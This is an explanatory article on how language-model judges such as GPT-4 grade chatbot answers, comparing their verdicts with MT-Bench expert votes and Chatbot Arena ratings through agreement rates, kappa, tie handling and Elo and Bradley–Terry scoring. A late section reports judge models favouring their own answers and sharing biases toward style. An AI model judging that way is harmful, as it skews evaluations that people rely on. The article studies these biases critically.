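# Do model judges agree with human preference? MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena ratings and the weakness of numeric grades

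## How model judges, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena work

A model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate other models' answers. The method spread in 2023, when chatbots had become useful for open-ended requests that have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but counting the words a travel blog post shares with a sample answer reveals little about the post's quality. People can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could do the work of human judges, whom they paid the equivalent of about 35 dollars an hour.

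A model judge can choose the better of two answers or give a single answer a numeric grade. Critics say these grades bunch together, vary between judges and often differ from the grades people give. Yet MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, ranks chatbots only by their average grade, and its ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots without knowing which is which. If single grades are as unreliable as critics think, the explanation for this match depends on exactly what the judge sees and how its output is then used.

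### The two judging formats

Zheng and colleagues published their prompts in full. For a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, and is asked to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The prompt lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't weight them or include a rule for when they conflict, such as when the more detailed answer is less accurate. The judge writes a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a script can read: A, B, or C for a tie. Zheng and colleagues also instruct the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

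Single-answer grading uses almost the same prompt, with one answer in place of two. The six factors are the same, and the judge again writes its explanation first. It then rates the answer "on a scale of 1 to 10", but Zheng and colleagues don't describe what a 3 or a 7 looks like, and they include no graded samples. Apart from the endpoints, the only grade in the prompt is a 5, which appears as an example of the output format. So the judge has to decide for itself what each number means, and nothing in the prompt ensures that its scale matches anyone else's.

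On mathematics and reasoning questions, GPT-4 could sometimes solve a problem when asked directly but still accept a wrong solution when acting as judge. Zheng and colleagues measured this on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they told it to work out the problem before judging, the failures fell to 6, but GPT-4 often copied mistakes from the answers into its own working. The failures fell to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately, without seeing the candidate answers, and then included that solution in the judging prompt as a reference.

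Choosing between two answers is the safer task, but grading answers one at a time takes far fewer calls to the judge model, which is the main reason to do it. Thirty chatbots make 435 pairs, so on a set of 160 questions, comparing every pair in both orders takes 139,200 calls, while grading each answer once takes 4,800. Adding one more chatbot takes another 9,600 calls with pairwise comparison and 160 with single-answer grading. Zheng and colleagues chose single-answer grading for MT-Bench for this reason, although they had warned that it might miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute grades would probably fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

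Grades are also easy to turn into verdicts. An answer graded 8 beats one graded 7, and equal grades make a tie. Researchers can then compare both formats with the same human votes.

### Swapping the order of the answers

In pairwise comparison, the verdict can depend on which answer the judge reads first. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, two chatbots explain business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, and both times it described that answer as more detailed.

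To measure the effect of answer order, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice. Each judge then saw the 80 pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and favoured the first position on 30%. Claude-v1, from the AI company Anthropic, was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first position on 75%. The instruction to ignore order seems to have had little effect. With a shorter prompt that left out both this instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 was consistent on 62.5% of the pairs, a drop of two pairs.

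To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. They recorded a win only if the same answer won both times, and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore produce only ties, which are uninformative but favour neither model. They also mention showing each pair only once, in random order, which takes half as many judgments. Individual verdicts are still biased, but over many comparisons the bias favours neither model.

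A "tie" in these data can therefore mean either that the judge rated the answers equally good or that it gave contradictory verdicts. Contradictions are more common when the chatbots are close in ability. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model from Meta, but on only 67.5% when GPT-3.5 faced Claude-v1. So the rule mostly creates ties where a tie is a fairly reasonable verdict.

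### MT-Bench

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and humanities and social science. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. One mathematics question defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, asks for $f(2)$, and then asks for an $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2)$ is 0, a chatbot that gets the first turn right can use that result to answer the second.

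The judge also needs to see the earlier conversation. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns in separate prompts, but GPT-4 then had trouble finding the answer that a follow-up question referred to. In one case it mixed up the two chatbots' lists and marked one chatbot down for elaborating the second idea on its own list. They then showed the judge the complete conversation and told it to focus on the second question.

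Each chatbot answers all 80 questions, GPT-4 grades every turn from 1 to 10, and the chatbot's score is the plain average:

$$\text{MT-Bench score} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_{160}}{160}$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_{160}$ are the individual grades. Each category counts equally, and so does each turn. A single grade has very little influence on the chatbot's score. If the judge gives an answer a 4 when it deserved a 9, the score falls by about 0.03.

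MT-Bench scores capture something that an exam misses. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-7B, a smaller chatbot they had made by training a LLaMA model on conversations shared by users. The two models scored 47.0 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but 2.61 and 6.00 on MT-Bench. LLaMA-13B had not been trained as an assistant, and its replies to open-ended questions tended to be repetitive or irrelevant. The size of the MT-Bench gap is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 grades on its own scale.

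### Chatbot Arena

The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS opened in spring 2023. In the procedure described in LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation or vote for the better one. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote, and LMSYS discards any vote cast when the names were visible. LMSYS collected 4,700 valid votes in the first week and, by Zheng and colleagues' count, around 30,000 in the first month.

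Chatbot Arena differs from MT-Bench in its questions and voting as well as its judges. Visitors bring their own questions, so the mix of topics depends on what they want that day. They vote by personal preference, without a list of six factors, and can also declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Each contest, which the site calls a "battle", gets one vote, from the person who asked the question. Arena data can therefore show how often GPT-4 agrees with the voter, but not how often a second voter would have agreed. To measure that, Zheng and colleagues had to recruit several people to judge the same MT-Bench answers.

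No visitor compares all the chatbots, and some pairs of chatbots meet rarely. LMSYS needed a way to turn scattered votes into one list, and it borrowed the Elo system from chess. Every model has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result when they meet. If model A leads model B by $d$ points, the predicted probability that A wins is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

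This gives 50% for equal ratings. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed Claude-v1 at 1178 and GPT-3.5 at 1130, a lead of 48 points, which predicts that Claude-v1 wins about 57% of the time. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and 400 points predicts 91%. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave them unchanged, and a rating of 1178 by itself doesn't show how good a model is.

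After each battle the system compares the prediction with the result:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - E)$$

$E$ is the predicted probability of winning, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating. $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. With $K = 32$, for example, Claude-v1 gains about 14 points if it beats GPT-3.5 from the position above and drops about 18 if it loses. A tie lowers its rating by about 2 points, because $E$ is slightly above ½. GPT-3.5's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

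### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Elo suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. Its updates give recent games more weight, so the same results in a different order produce different ratings. LMSYS found that its ratings varied considerably for this reason, and for a time it shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results. It changed the method in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) gives two reasons. The site has a record of every battle, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time, and a language model with fixed weights does not get better or worse over time.

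The replacement, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model $i$ a constant strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

This is the Elo curve in other units, with 400 Elo points equal to $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on the new scale. The new fitting method uses all the votes together to find the strengths that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the votes no longer affects the result. With only two models, if A wins 570 of 1,000 battles, its lead is $400 \times \log_{10}(570/430)$, or about 49 points. With many models, two that have never met can still be compared through their shared opponents. LMSYS reported that the ranking hardly changed but that the ratings became more stable and the confidence intervals more accurate.

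Arena ratings are reliable only if each model's strength stays constant. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, so LMSYS listed dated versions separately. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differed by 49 points. At first, LMSYS could not tell whether voters actually preferred the older version or whether the voters and opponents had changed.

Arena ratings also depend on how ties are counted. LMSYS treats a tie as half a win and half a loss. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties made up roughly 30 to 40% of battles in three Arena datasets. Suppose A wins 400 battles against B, loses 250 and ties 350. Counting the ties as halves gives A a lead of about 53 points, while dropping them gives 82. A leads either way, but the gap is about half as large again without the ties. Tang and colleagues also found that ties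 had little to do with how close the two ratings were. Ties were more frequent on very easy questions, which any chatbot answers well, and skipping the rating updates for ties improved predictions of later battles by a relative 1 to 3% in most of their tests. An Arena rating therefore summarizes human votes under certain conventions, which affect the distances between models more than their order.

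According to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the site changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026 and is now a company with more than 100 million dollars in annualized revenue from paid evaluations. Arena also ranks AI agents. Instead of pairwise votes, these rankings use signals from real working sessions, such as whether users approve the result and how quickly the agent recovers from errors.

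### Single answers and whole models

Evidence about model judges comes at two levels. At the item level, a grade or vote concerns one answer or one pair of answers. At the model level, an MT-Bench score or Arena rating describes a whole chatbot by combining results from many items. Much of the confusion over whether judges "agree with humans" comes from mixing up these levels.

The invented grades below show how much the two can differ. A model judge and a person each graded the answers of chatbots P and Q to the same five questions.

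| Question | Judge's grade for P | Judge's grade for Q | Person's grade for P | Person's grade for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The judge agrees with the person at the model level, since both rank P ahead of Q. They agree less at the item level, where they name the same winner only on questions 3 and 5. They choose opposite winners on questions 1 and 2, and on question 4 the judge gives a tie while the person prefers P.

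Although the judge ranked P and Q correctly, its grades for individual answers differed from the person's. The judge gave an 8 to five of the ten answers, and the person gave those five 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3. If a company used a grade of 8 from the judge as the threshold for showing answers to customers, it would show them some that this person considered poor.

Agreement, correlation and calibration are three different ways to compare a model judge with people. Agreement measures whether the judge and a person give the same verdict on the same comparison. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together; for MT-Bench and the Arena, these are scores for whole chatbots. Calibration concerns whether an 8 from the judge means the same as an 8 from a person. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another,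 so good agreement or correlation isn't enough to show that its grades are calibrated.

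## Agreement on individual comparisons

Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and people agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This is the best-known agreement rate for a model judge. It is accurate, but it excludes about a third of the votes, and comparisons between a strong chatbot and a weak one raise it considerably.

Zheng and colleagues define the rate as a probability. Choose a question at random, choose one judge of each type at random, and see whether the two verdicts match. To measure agreement among people, choose two different people who voted on the same question. Over a set of votes, this comes to

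$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of verdicts that match}}{\text{all pairs of verdicts}}$$

The agreement rate can cover all verdicts, including ties, or only the cases where both judges named a winner. The two versions differ by about 20 percentage points.

### The 2023 experiment

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B each answered all 80 MT-Bench questions, and the model judges compared all 15 pairs of these six chatbots. Zheng and colleagues also recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, whom they call experts because they expected more skill from them than from average crowd workers. Each person compared the answers of two anonymous chatbots on at least 20 randomly chosen questions and voted after each turn. They could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning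 questions. Together they cast about 3,000 votes. For a second test, the researchers randomly sampled 3,000 single-turn Chatbot Arena votes, cast from 2,114 internet addresses, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judge the same answers.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench, first turn | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
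| Two people, MT-Bench, first turn | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench, second turn | 66% | 1,325 | 85% | 864 |
| Two people, MT-Bench, second turn | 67% | 707 | 82% | 474 |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 3,066 | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena voter | 54% | 3,061 | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude-v1 and an Arena voter | 53% | 3,062 | 84% | 1,475 |

These are the results for pairwise comparison. GPT-4's single-answer grades, turned into verdicts, did about as well without ties and somewhat worse with them.

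In three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, and in the fourth it agreed slightly less often. If the votes were independent, the gap between 85% and 81% would have a standard error of about 2 points, but the true uncertainty is greater because the same people and questions appear many times. It is fair to say that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but saying it agrees more often would overstate the results.

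Two details of the voting could have affected these numbers. Voters read almost the same instructions as GPT-4, but the voting page also asked them to use the tie button "sparsely". Whenever a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the page showed the voter GPT-4's written judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

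Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge. It also makes the agreement rate harder to interpret, because they don't state whether they counted the original votes or the revised ones. If they counted the revised votes, and a third of the people who first disagreed with GPT-4 had switched to its side, an agreement rate of 85% would have been about 77% before the switching. Even if they counted only the original votes, people who had read several of GPT-4's explanations might have judged later answers more as GPT-4 would. A large distortion is unlikely, though, because GPT-4 agreed just as well with the votes from Arena visitors, who never saw a model's verdict.

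### Ties and contradictions

The 85% agreement figure covers 859 of the 1,343 votes, or 64%. In the other 484, the person or GPT-4 declared a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which counts as having no winner.

When at least one of them picked no winner, GPT-4 and the person agreed about a third of the time. An agreement rate of 66% on all 1,343 votes means about 886 matching verdicts, and 85% of the 859 votes where both picked a winner is about 730. The remaining 156 matches, out of 484 votes, must be shared ties. Over the whole set, GPT-4 and the person named the same winner in 54% of cases.

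Dropping ties helps weak judges most. On the Arena votes, Claude-v1 was 11 points behind GPT-4 with ties included and 3 points behind without them, but its verdicts contradicted each other so often that dropping ties left fewer than half of the votes to count. Zheng and colleagues note that all three models did well when they gave a clear verdict, and that GPT-4 gave clear verdicts more often. For someone who needs a verdict on every comparison, the three judges differ much more than their agreement rates without ties (87%, 83% and 84%) suggest.

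The votes that remain once ties are excluded are also an uneven sample of the questions. In a breakdown of position bias by category, verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions in 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons, but only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities comparisons. Since an inconsistent verdict counts as a tie, the agreement rate without ties gives more weight to questions with checkable answers and less to open-ended writing, which was the main reason for using a model judge.

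This also affects the comparison between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, and its contradictory verdicts were excluded. People voted once and were asked to avoid ties, so their hesitant votes stayed in. The 85% and the 81% therefore come from different selections of votes, and GPT-4's selection is probably easier to agree on.

Including ties also distorts the agreement rate. It counts GPT-4's contradictory verdicts as judgments that the answers were equally good, then compares them with the votes of people who had been discouraged from declaring ties. Some of the mismatches therefore come from the rules rather than from differences of opinion. The rate with ties probably understates how much GPT-4 and people agreed, and the rate without ties overstates it.

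A judge can consistently prefer answers that people don't, so making it more consistent doesn't necessarily increase its agreement with people. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency on the test with two very similar answers rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who pick winners by coin flip agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 50% without ties is worth nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

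$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Zheng and colleagues give 50% as the chance level for two verdicts and 33% for three. After correcting for chance at those levels, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people becomes 0.70 and the 81% agreement among people becomes 0.62. With ties included, GPT-4's 66% becomes 0.49 and the 63% among people becomes about 0.45. The Arena figures of 87% without ties and 64% with ties become 0.74 and 0.46. Strictly, Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement, $p_e$, from how often each judge gives each verdict. The vote counts imply that people declared ties about a fifth of the time and GPT-4 about a quarter, which puts chance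 agreement at 35% instead of 33% and hardly changes the result.

GPT-4 remains level with people after the correction, since both figures shrink. But the corrected figure of 0.49, taken over all the votes, puts agreement between GPT-4 and a person about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement, which is weaker than "85% agreement" suggests.

Random guessing is also a rather weak baseline. If people prefer GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B in 95% of their decisive votes, a judge that always picks the chatbot with the better reputation, without reading the answers, agrees with those votes 95% of the time. Several of the 15 pairs in the MT-Bench experiment were about that lopsided. LLaMA-13B's average win rate against the other chatbots was 15% in writing, its joint best category, and 2% in coding.

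Zheng and colleagues measured agreement separately for each pair of chatbots, excluding ties. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots had similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge that always picked the chatbot with the better reputation would also score nearly 100% on the lopsided pairs, so GPT-4's agreement there is little evidence that it judges the answers. On evenly matched pairs, that judge would score only about 50%, so GPT-4's 70% must come from the answers themselves. This 70% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

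The average of 85% depends on which chatbots Zheng and colleagues included. It would have been higher with more pairs like GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and nearer 70% with only close rivals. Developers mostly want to compare a new model with its closest competitors or its own previous version, so 70% is the more useful number for them. Zheng and colleagues don't break down agreement among people in the same way, so it isn't clear whether a second person would have done better on the close pairs.

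After training, Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, agreed with voters nearly as often as GPT-4 did when ties were excluded. Before training, between 22% and 79% of its outputs, depending on the prompt, were in a format that the script could not read. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 Arena votes to choose between A, B and a tie. On the same 3,000 test votes that GPT-4 had judged, it then matched voters 85.5% of the time without ties and 56.8% with them. Here too, the gap between the two judges is clear only when ties are included.

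### Why a judge can match people better than they match each other

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by choosing the more popular answer. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement among them is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement with them is 2/3.

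The same reasoning gives a limit on how well any judge can do. Suppose that on every question each voter independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two voters agree if both pick the popular answer, which has probability $p^2$, or if both pick the other one, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Their agreement rate $h$ is therefore

$$h = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}$$

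For $h = 0.81$, the square root is about 0.79 and $p$ is about 0.89. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen voter 89% of the time. No judge could do better, because the other 11% of votes are for the less popular answer. Under this model, GPT-4's 85% is about 4 points below the limit.

Voters disagree more on some questions than on others, which lowers the limit. In the most extreme case, everyone agrees on 62% of the questions and voters split evenly on the other 38%. Two voters still agree 81% of the time ($0.62 + 0.38/2$), but no judge can match a voter more often than that, because no judge can do better than chance on an even split. With $h = 0.81$, the limit is between 81% and 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions, so 89% is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

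In this model, a judge that picks the popular answer with probability $q$ matches a single voter with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. If $q$ equals $p$, this is $h$, so the judge is as good as one more voter. To reach 85% when $p$ is 0.89, $q$ must be about 0.94, which would make GPT-4 somewhat better than a typical graduate student at picking the answer most graduate students prefer. But this estimate uses the 85% and 81% unadjusted, and GPT-4's figure is probably higher because of the easier selection of votes.

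Zheng and colleagues tried to measure the limit directly by checking how often individual people agreed with the majority verdict on each comparison, excluding ties. They found 90% agreement on the first turn and 91% on the second. These figures are close to the 89% but do little to confirm it, because they largely restate the rate at which two people agree. On the first turn, 1,343 human votes covered 821 comparisons, or only about 1.6 votes each. When only two people have voted, they either agree, and both match the "majority", or disagree, and Zheng and colleagues count half a match for each. If two people agree 81% of the time, the result has to be $(1 + 0.81)/2$, or 90.5%.

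For the same reason, comparing GPT-4 with the majority reveals little. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict 85% of the time, no more often than it agreed with single voters. With only one or two votes on a comparison, the two rates are bound to be equal, so this result isn't evidence that GPT-4 doesn't follow the majority. Testing whether it does would take several votes on every comparison, perhaps five or more.

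Agreement also depends on who votes. Zheng and colleagues judged some of the answers themselves and kept these votes separate. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them on 92% of 201 votes, compared with 85% agreement with the recruited graduate students. The researchers and the students agreed with each other 83% of the time. The researchers had written both the questions and GPT-4's instructions, so the instructions may have reflected their idea of a good answer more closely than the students'. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers was 88% on the second turn, so the advantage was not very stable.

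### Experts and the Arena crowd

In a 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS checked how reliable the platform's voters were. They had two Berkeley graduate students act as experts and judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, and others between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which chatbot was which. They checked the answers against outside sources such as a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, probably much longer than a typical visitor. GPT-4 also judged the same answers.

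| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo vs Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo vs GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 and Arena voter | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and expert 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and expert 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

GPT-4 was about as good as an Arena voter at predicting what a careful expert would prefer. It agreed with the expert more often than the voters did in three of the four cases, and its agreement averaged 79%, compared with 77% for the voters. The experts themselves disagreed in 10 to 20% of battles, mostly because the question had no single right answer and either response was defensible.

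LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, but the contests were lopsided. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13B was 81.2% with Arena voters and 89.4% with expert 1. If every verdict had named a winner and two judges had voted independently at those rates, both would have picked GPT-4-Turbo in 72.6% of battles and Llama-2-13B in another 2.0%. Chance alone would give 74.6% agreement, slightly more than the 72.8% that LMSYS observed.

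The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.5 for the two experts on this pair, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for GPT-4 with the voters and with either expert on both pairs. These values are rough, because the calculation ignores ties and kappa is very sensitive when nearly all verdicts go one way. They still show that an agreement rate in the 70s can be not much better than chance. Everyone agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was usually better, but they agreed much less about which battles were the exceptions, and a judge of individual answers has to get those right too.

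LMSYS attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Arena votes therefore reflect some carelessness as well as taste, and when a model judge disagrees with a vote, the model's judgment may be more accurate.

### Agreement in 2026

By 2026 the judges were far more capable than GPT-4 had been in 2023, but they agreed with people only slightly more often. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five newer models with nine methods for reducing bias, on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and two smaller sets. The best combination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that combined several inexpensive corrections, reached 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, compared with 66% and 0.49 for GPT-4 with ties included. The same prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points to 69.5%, so the prompt made more difference than the choice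 between these two models.

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 30, 2026) compared twelve models' verdicts with human votes on 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, as summarized in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

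In 2023, GPT-4 alone agreed with Arena voters 87% of the time, excluding ties. A unanimous panel of better judges should have exceeded that, especially since judges ought to be unanimous mostly in battles where one answer is clearly better.

Part of the difference may come from how the studies count ties. A panel that names a winner can't match a voter who declares a tie, and Han and Kim's summary doesn't mention how Arena treated such votes. In the 2025 Arena data that Han and Kim used in their own study, 27% of the votes at the corresponding stage of filtering named no winner. If the same was true of the unanimous battles and Arena counted those votes as disagreements, the panel matched 83% of the voters who named a winner, and agreement has changed little since 2023. But ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Han and Kim removed all votes without a winner from their own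 sample of 4,000 battles and still found low agreement, with a median kappa of 0.22 across five judges.

Closer contests are another likely cause. In 2023 many battles paired a leading chatbot with a much weaker one. By early 2024, LMSYS was concentrating votes on pairs of similar strength, because those results were the least certain. GPT-4's agreement with people was already down to about 70% on the closest pairs in MT-Bench. If two excellent answers differ mainly in tone or layout, people may have no shared preference for a judge to match. This explains low agreement in general better than it explains the unanimous battles. If the answers were that close, at least one of the twelve judges would probably have picked the other.

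Twelve matching verdicts are very strong evidence if the judges make independent mistakes. Suppose each judge sides with most voters 70% of the time. The odds that a unanimous panel agrees with most voters are then $(0.7/0.3)^{12}$, or about 26,000 to 1. The panel would almost always match the majority preference, and the 60.6% could only come from voters disagreeing with each other. In the notation above, $p$ would be 0.606, and two voters shown the same battle would agree with probability $0.606^2 + 0.394^2$, or 52%.

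That is barely better than a coin flip, which is hard to believe for battles where all twelve judges picked the same winner. The graduate students in 2023 agreed with each other 81% of the time, and Arena voters agreed with experts 73 to 83% of the time, though in easier contests. At the other extreme, if the voters of 2026 were as consistent as those graduate students, with $p$ at 0.89, the unanimous panel would have disagreed with most voters in more than a third of its verdicts, which would mean the judges share a strong preference that people lack.

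Noisy votes and shared bias probably both contribute to the disagreement between judges and voters. In Han and Kim's sample, three judges from different companies all opposed the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each of them named a winner, although independent disagreements would have produced only 3.5%. A bias shared by the judges would explain this, but so would a voter choosing the worse answer, since every competent judge would then disagree with the vote. Han and Kim found that these joint disagreements were less common when one model was clearly stronger, which fits noisy votes, but they note that the two causes can't be told apart with only one vote per battle. Having a second person vote on the same answers would make them much easier to separate.

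Other evidence also suggests that model judges resemble each other. With ties excluded, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other on 94 to 96% of comparisons in the 2023 Arena data, but with voters on only 83 to 87%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, had eight models judge the same comparisons. Five of them, from xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Moonshot, agreed more strongly with one another than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight predicted human choices less well than Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on human preferences. If the eight models' mistakes had been independent, the vote should have cancelled out many of them.

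### Judges and their own answers

Arena's headline result was that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If the 70% is a ratio, a model whose answers voters chose in 40% of its battles would choose its own answers in 68% of them. Most of the judges also favoured other models from their own company.

Zheng and colleagues looked in 2023 for signs that model judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency. They left the question open because the differences were small and the judges favoured some other models too. The expert check at LMSYS found slight evidence of the opposite. GPT-4 gave its own successor, GPT-4-Turbo, a win rate of 78.8% against Llama-2-13B, lower than the voters or either expert did.

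However, a gap between a model and the voters doesn't prove that the model is biased. Strong models often write the better answer, and then they should prefer it, even if a hurried voter does not. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified self-preference from bias by comparing the judges' choices with objective measures of quality. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better, but models still tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Arena's 70% compares judges with voters, so it presumably includes both justified self-preference and bias.

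Self-preference can't explain the unanimous verdicts. At most two of the twelve judges can have written the answers in a given battle, and even together with other models from their families, they are unlikely to make up the whole panel. When a judge joins the rest of the panel in choosing the other model's answer over its own, the judges must have something else in common.

### What judges and people look for

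Model judges may disagree with voters because the judges give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. Han and Kim suggest this as a possible reason why the larger Anthropic models in their study agreed with voters less than two cheaper models did, but they did not test it.

*DSArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, provides some support. On 500 comparisons, three model judges gave more weight than people did to statistical justification, and less to visual clarity and presentation. People chose the agent that finished sooner in 37.4% of cases, against an average of 31.1% for the judges, which more often favoured analyses with more tool calls and generated files. This doesn't quite show that the judges were better at recognizing correct work, because many tool calls are a sign of effort and an analysis can include the wrong statistical test.

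Presentation also influences model judges. The largest bias Soumik measured was in style, mostly a preference for text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the model, whereas position bias was 0.04 or less. It is therefore doubtful that judges are simply more rigorous than voters, since both respond to appearance, though possibly to different features of it.

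Model judges often disagree with experts as well as with casual voters. For *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers compared research proposals without knowing who had written them. Fourteen current model judges matched the researchers' overall preferences in 59.5 to 72.6% of cases, on a measure called soft accuracy, and most scored in the low to middle 60s. On feasibility, only three exceeded 60%. The judges showed at most a moderate preference for longer proposals, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores. Judging an untested idea is highly subjective, and two researchers would often disagree too. But these voters were specialists, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation for their disagreement with the judges.

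### Matching votes and being right

A high agreement rate shows that a judge predicts human votes. Whether it also picks the better answer depends on the question. The quality of a birthday poem depends mostly on what people like, so a judge that disagrees with most readers has made a mistake. But when someone asks for the dose of a medicine, the better answer is the correct one, even if most people vote for another.

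On factual questions, the rate of agreement with votes can understate or overstate a judge's accuracy. It falls when the judge detects an error that the voter missed and rises when both accept a confident wrong answer. GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong solutions in mathematics, and LMSYS found that Arena voters overlooked factual errors, so both situations must occur. The 60.6% for unanimous panels could therefore be due to errors by the judges, the voters or both.

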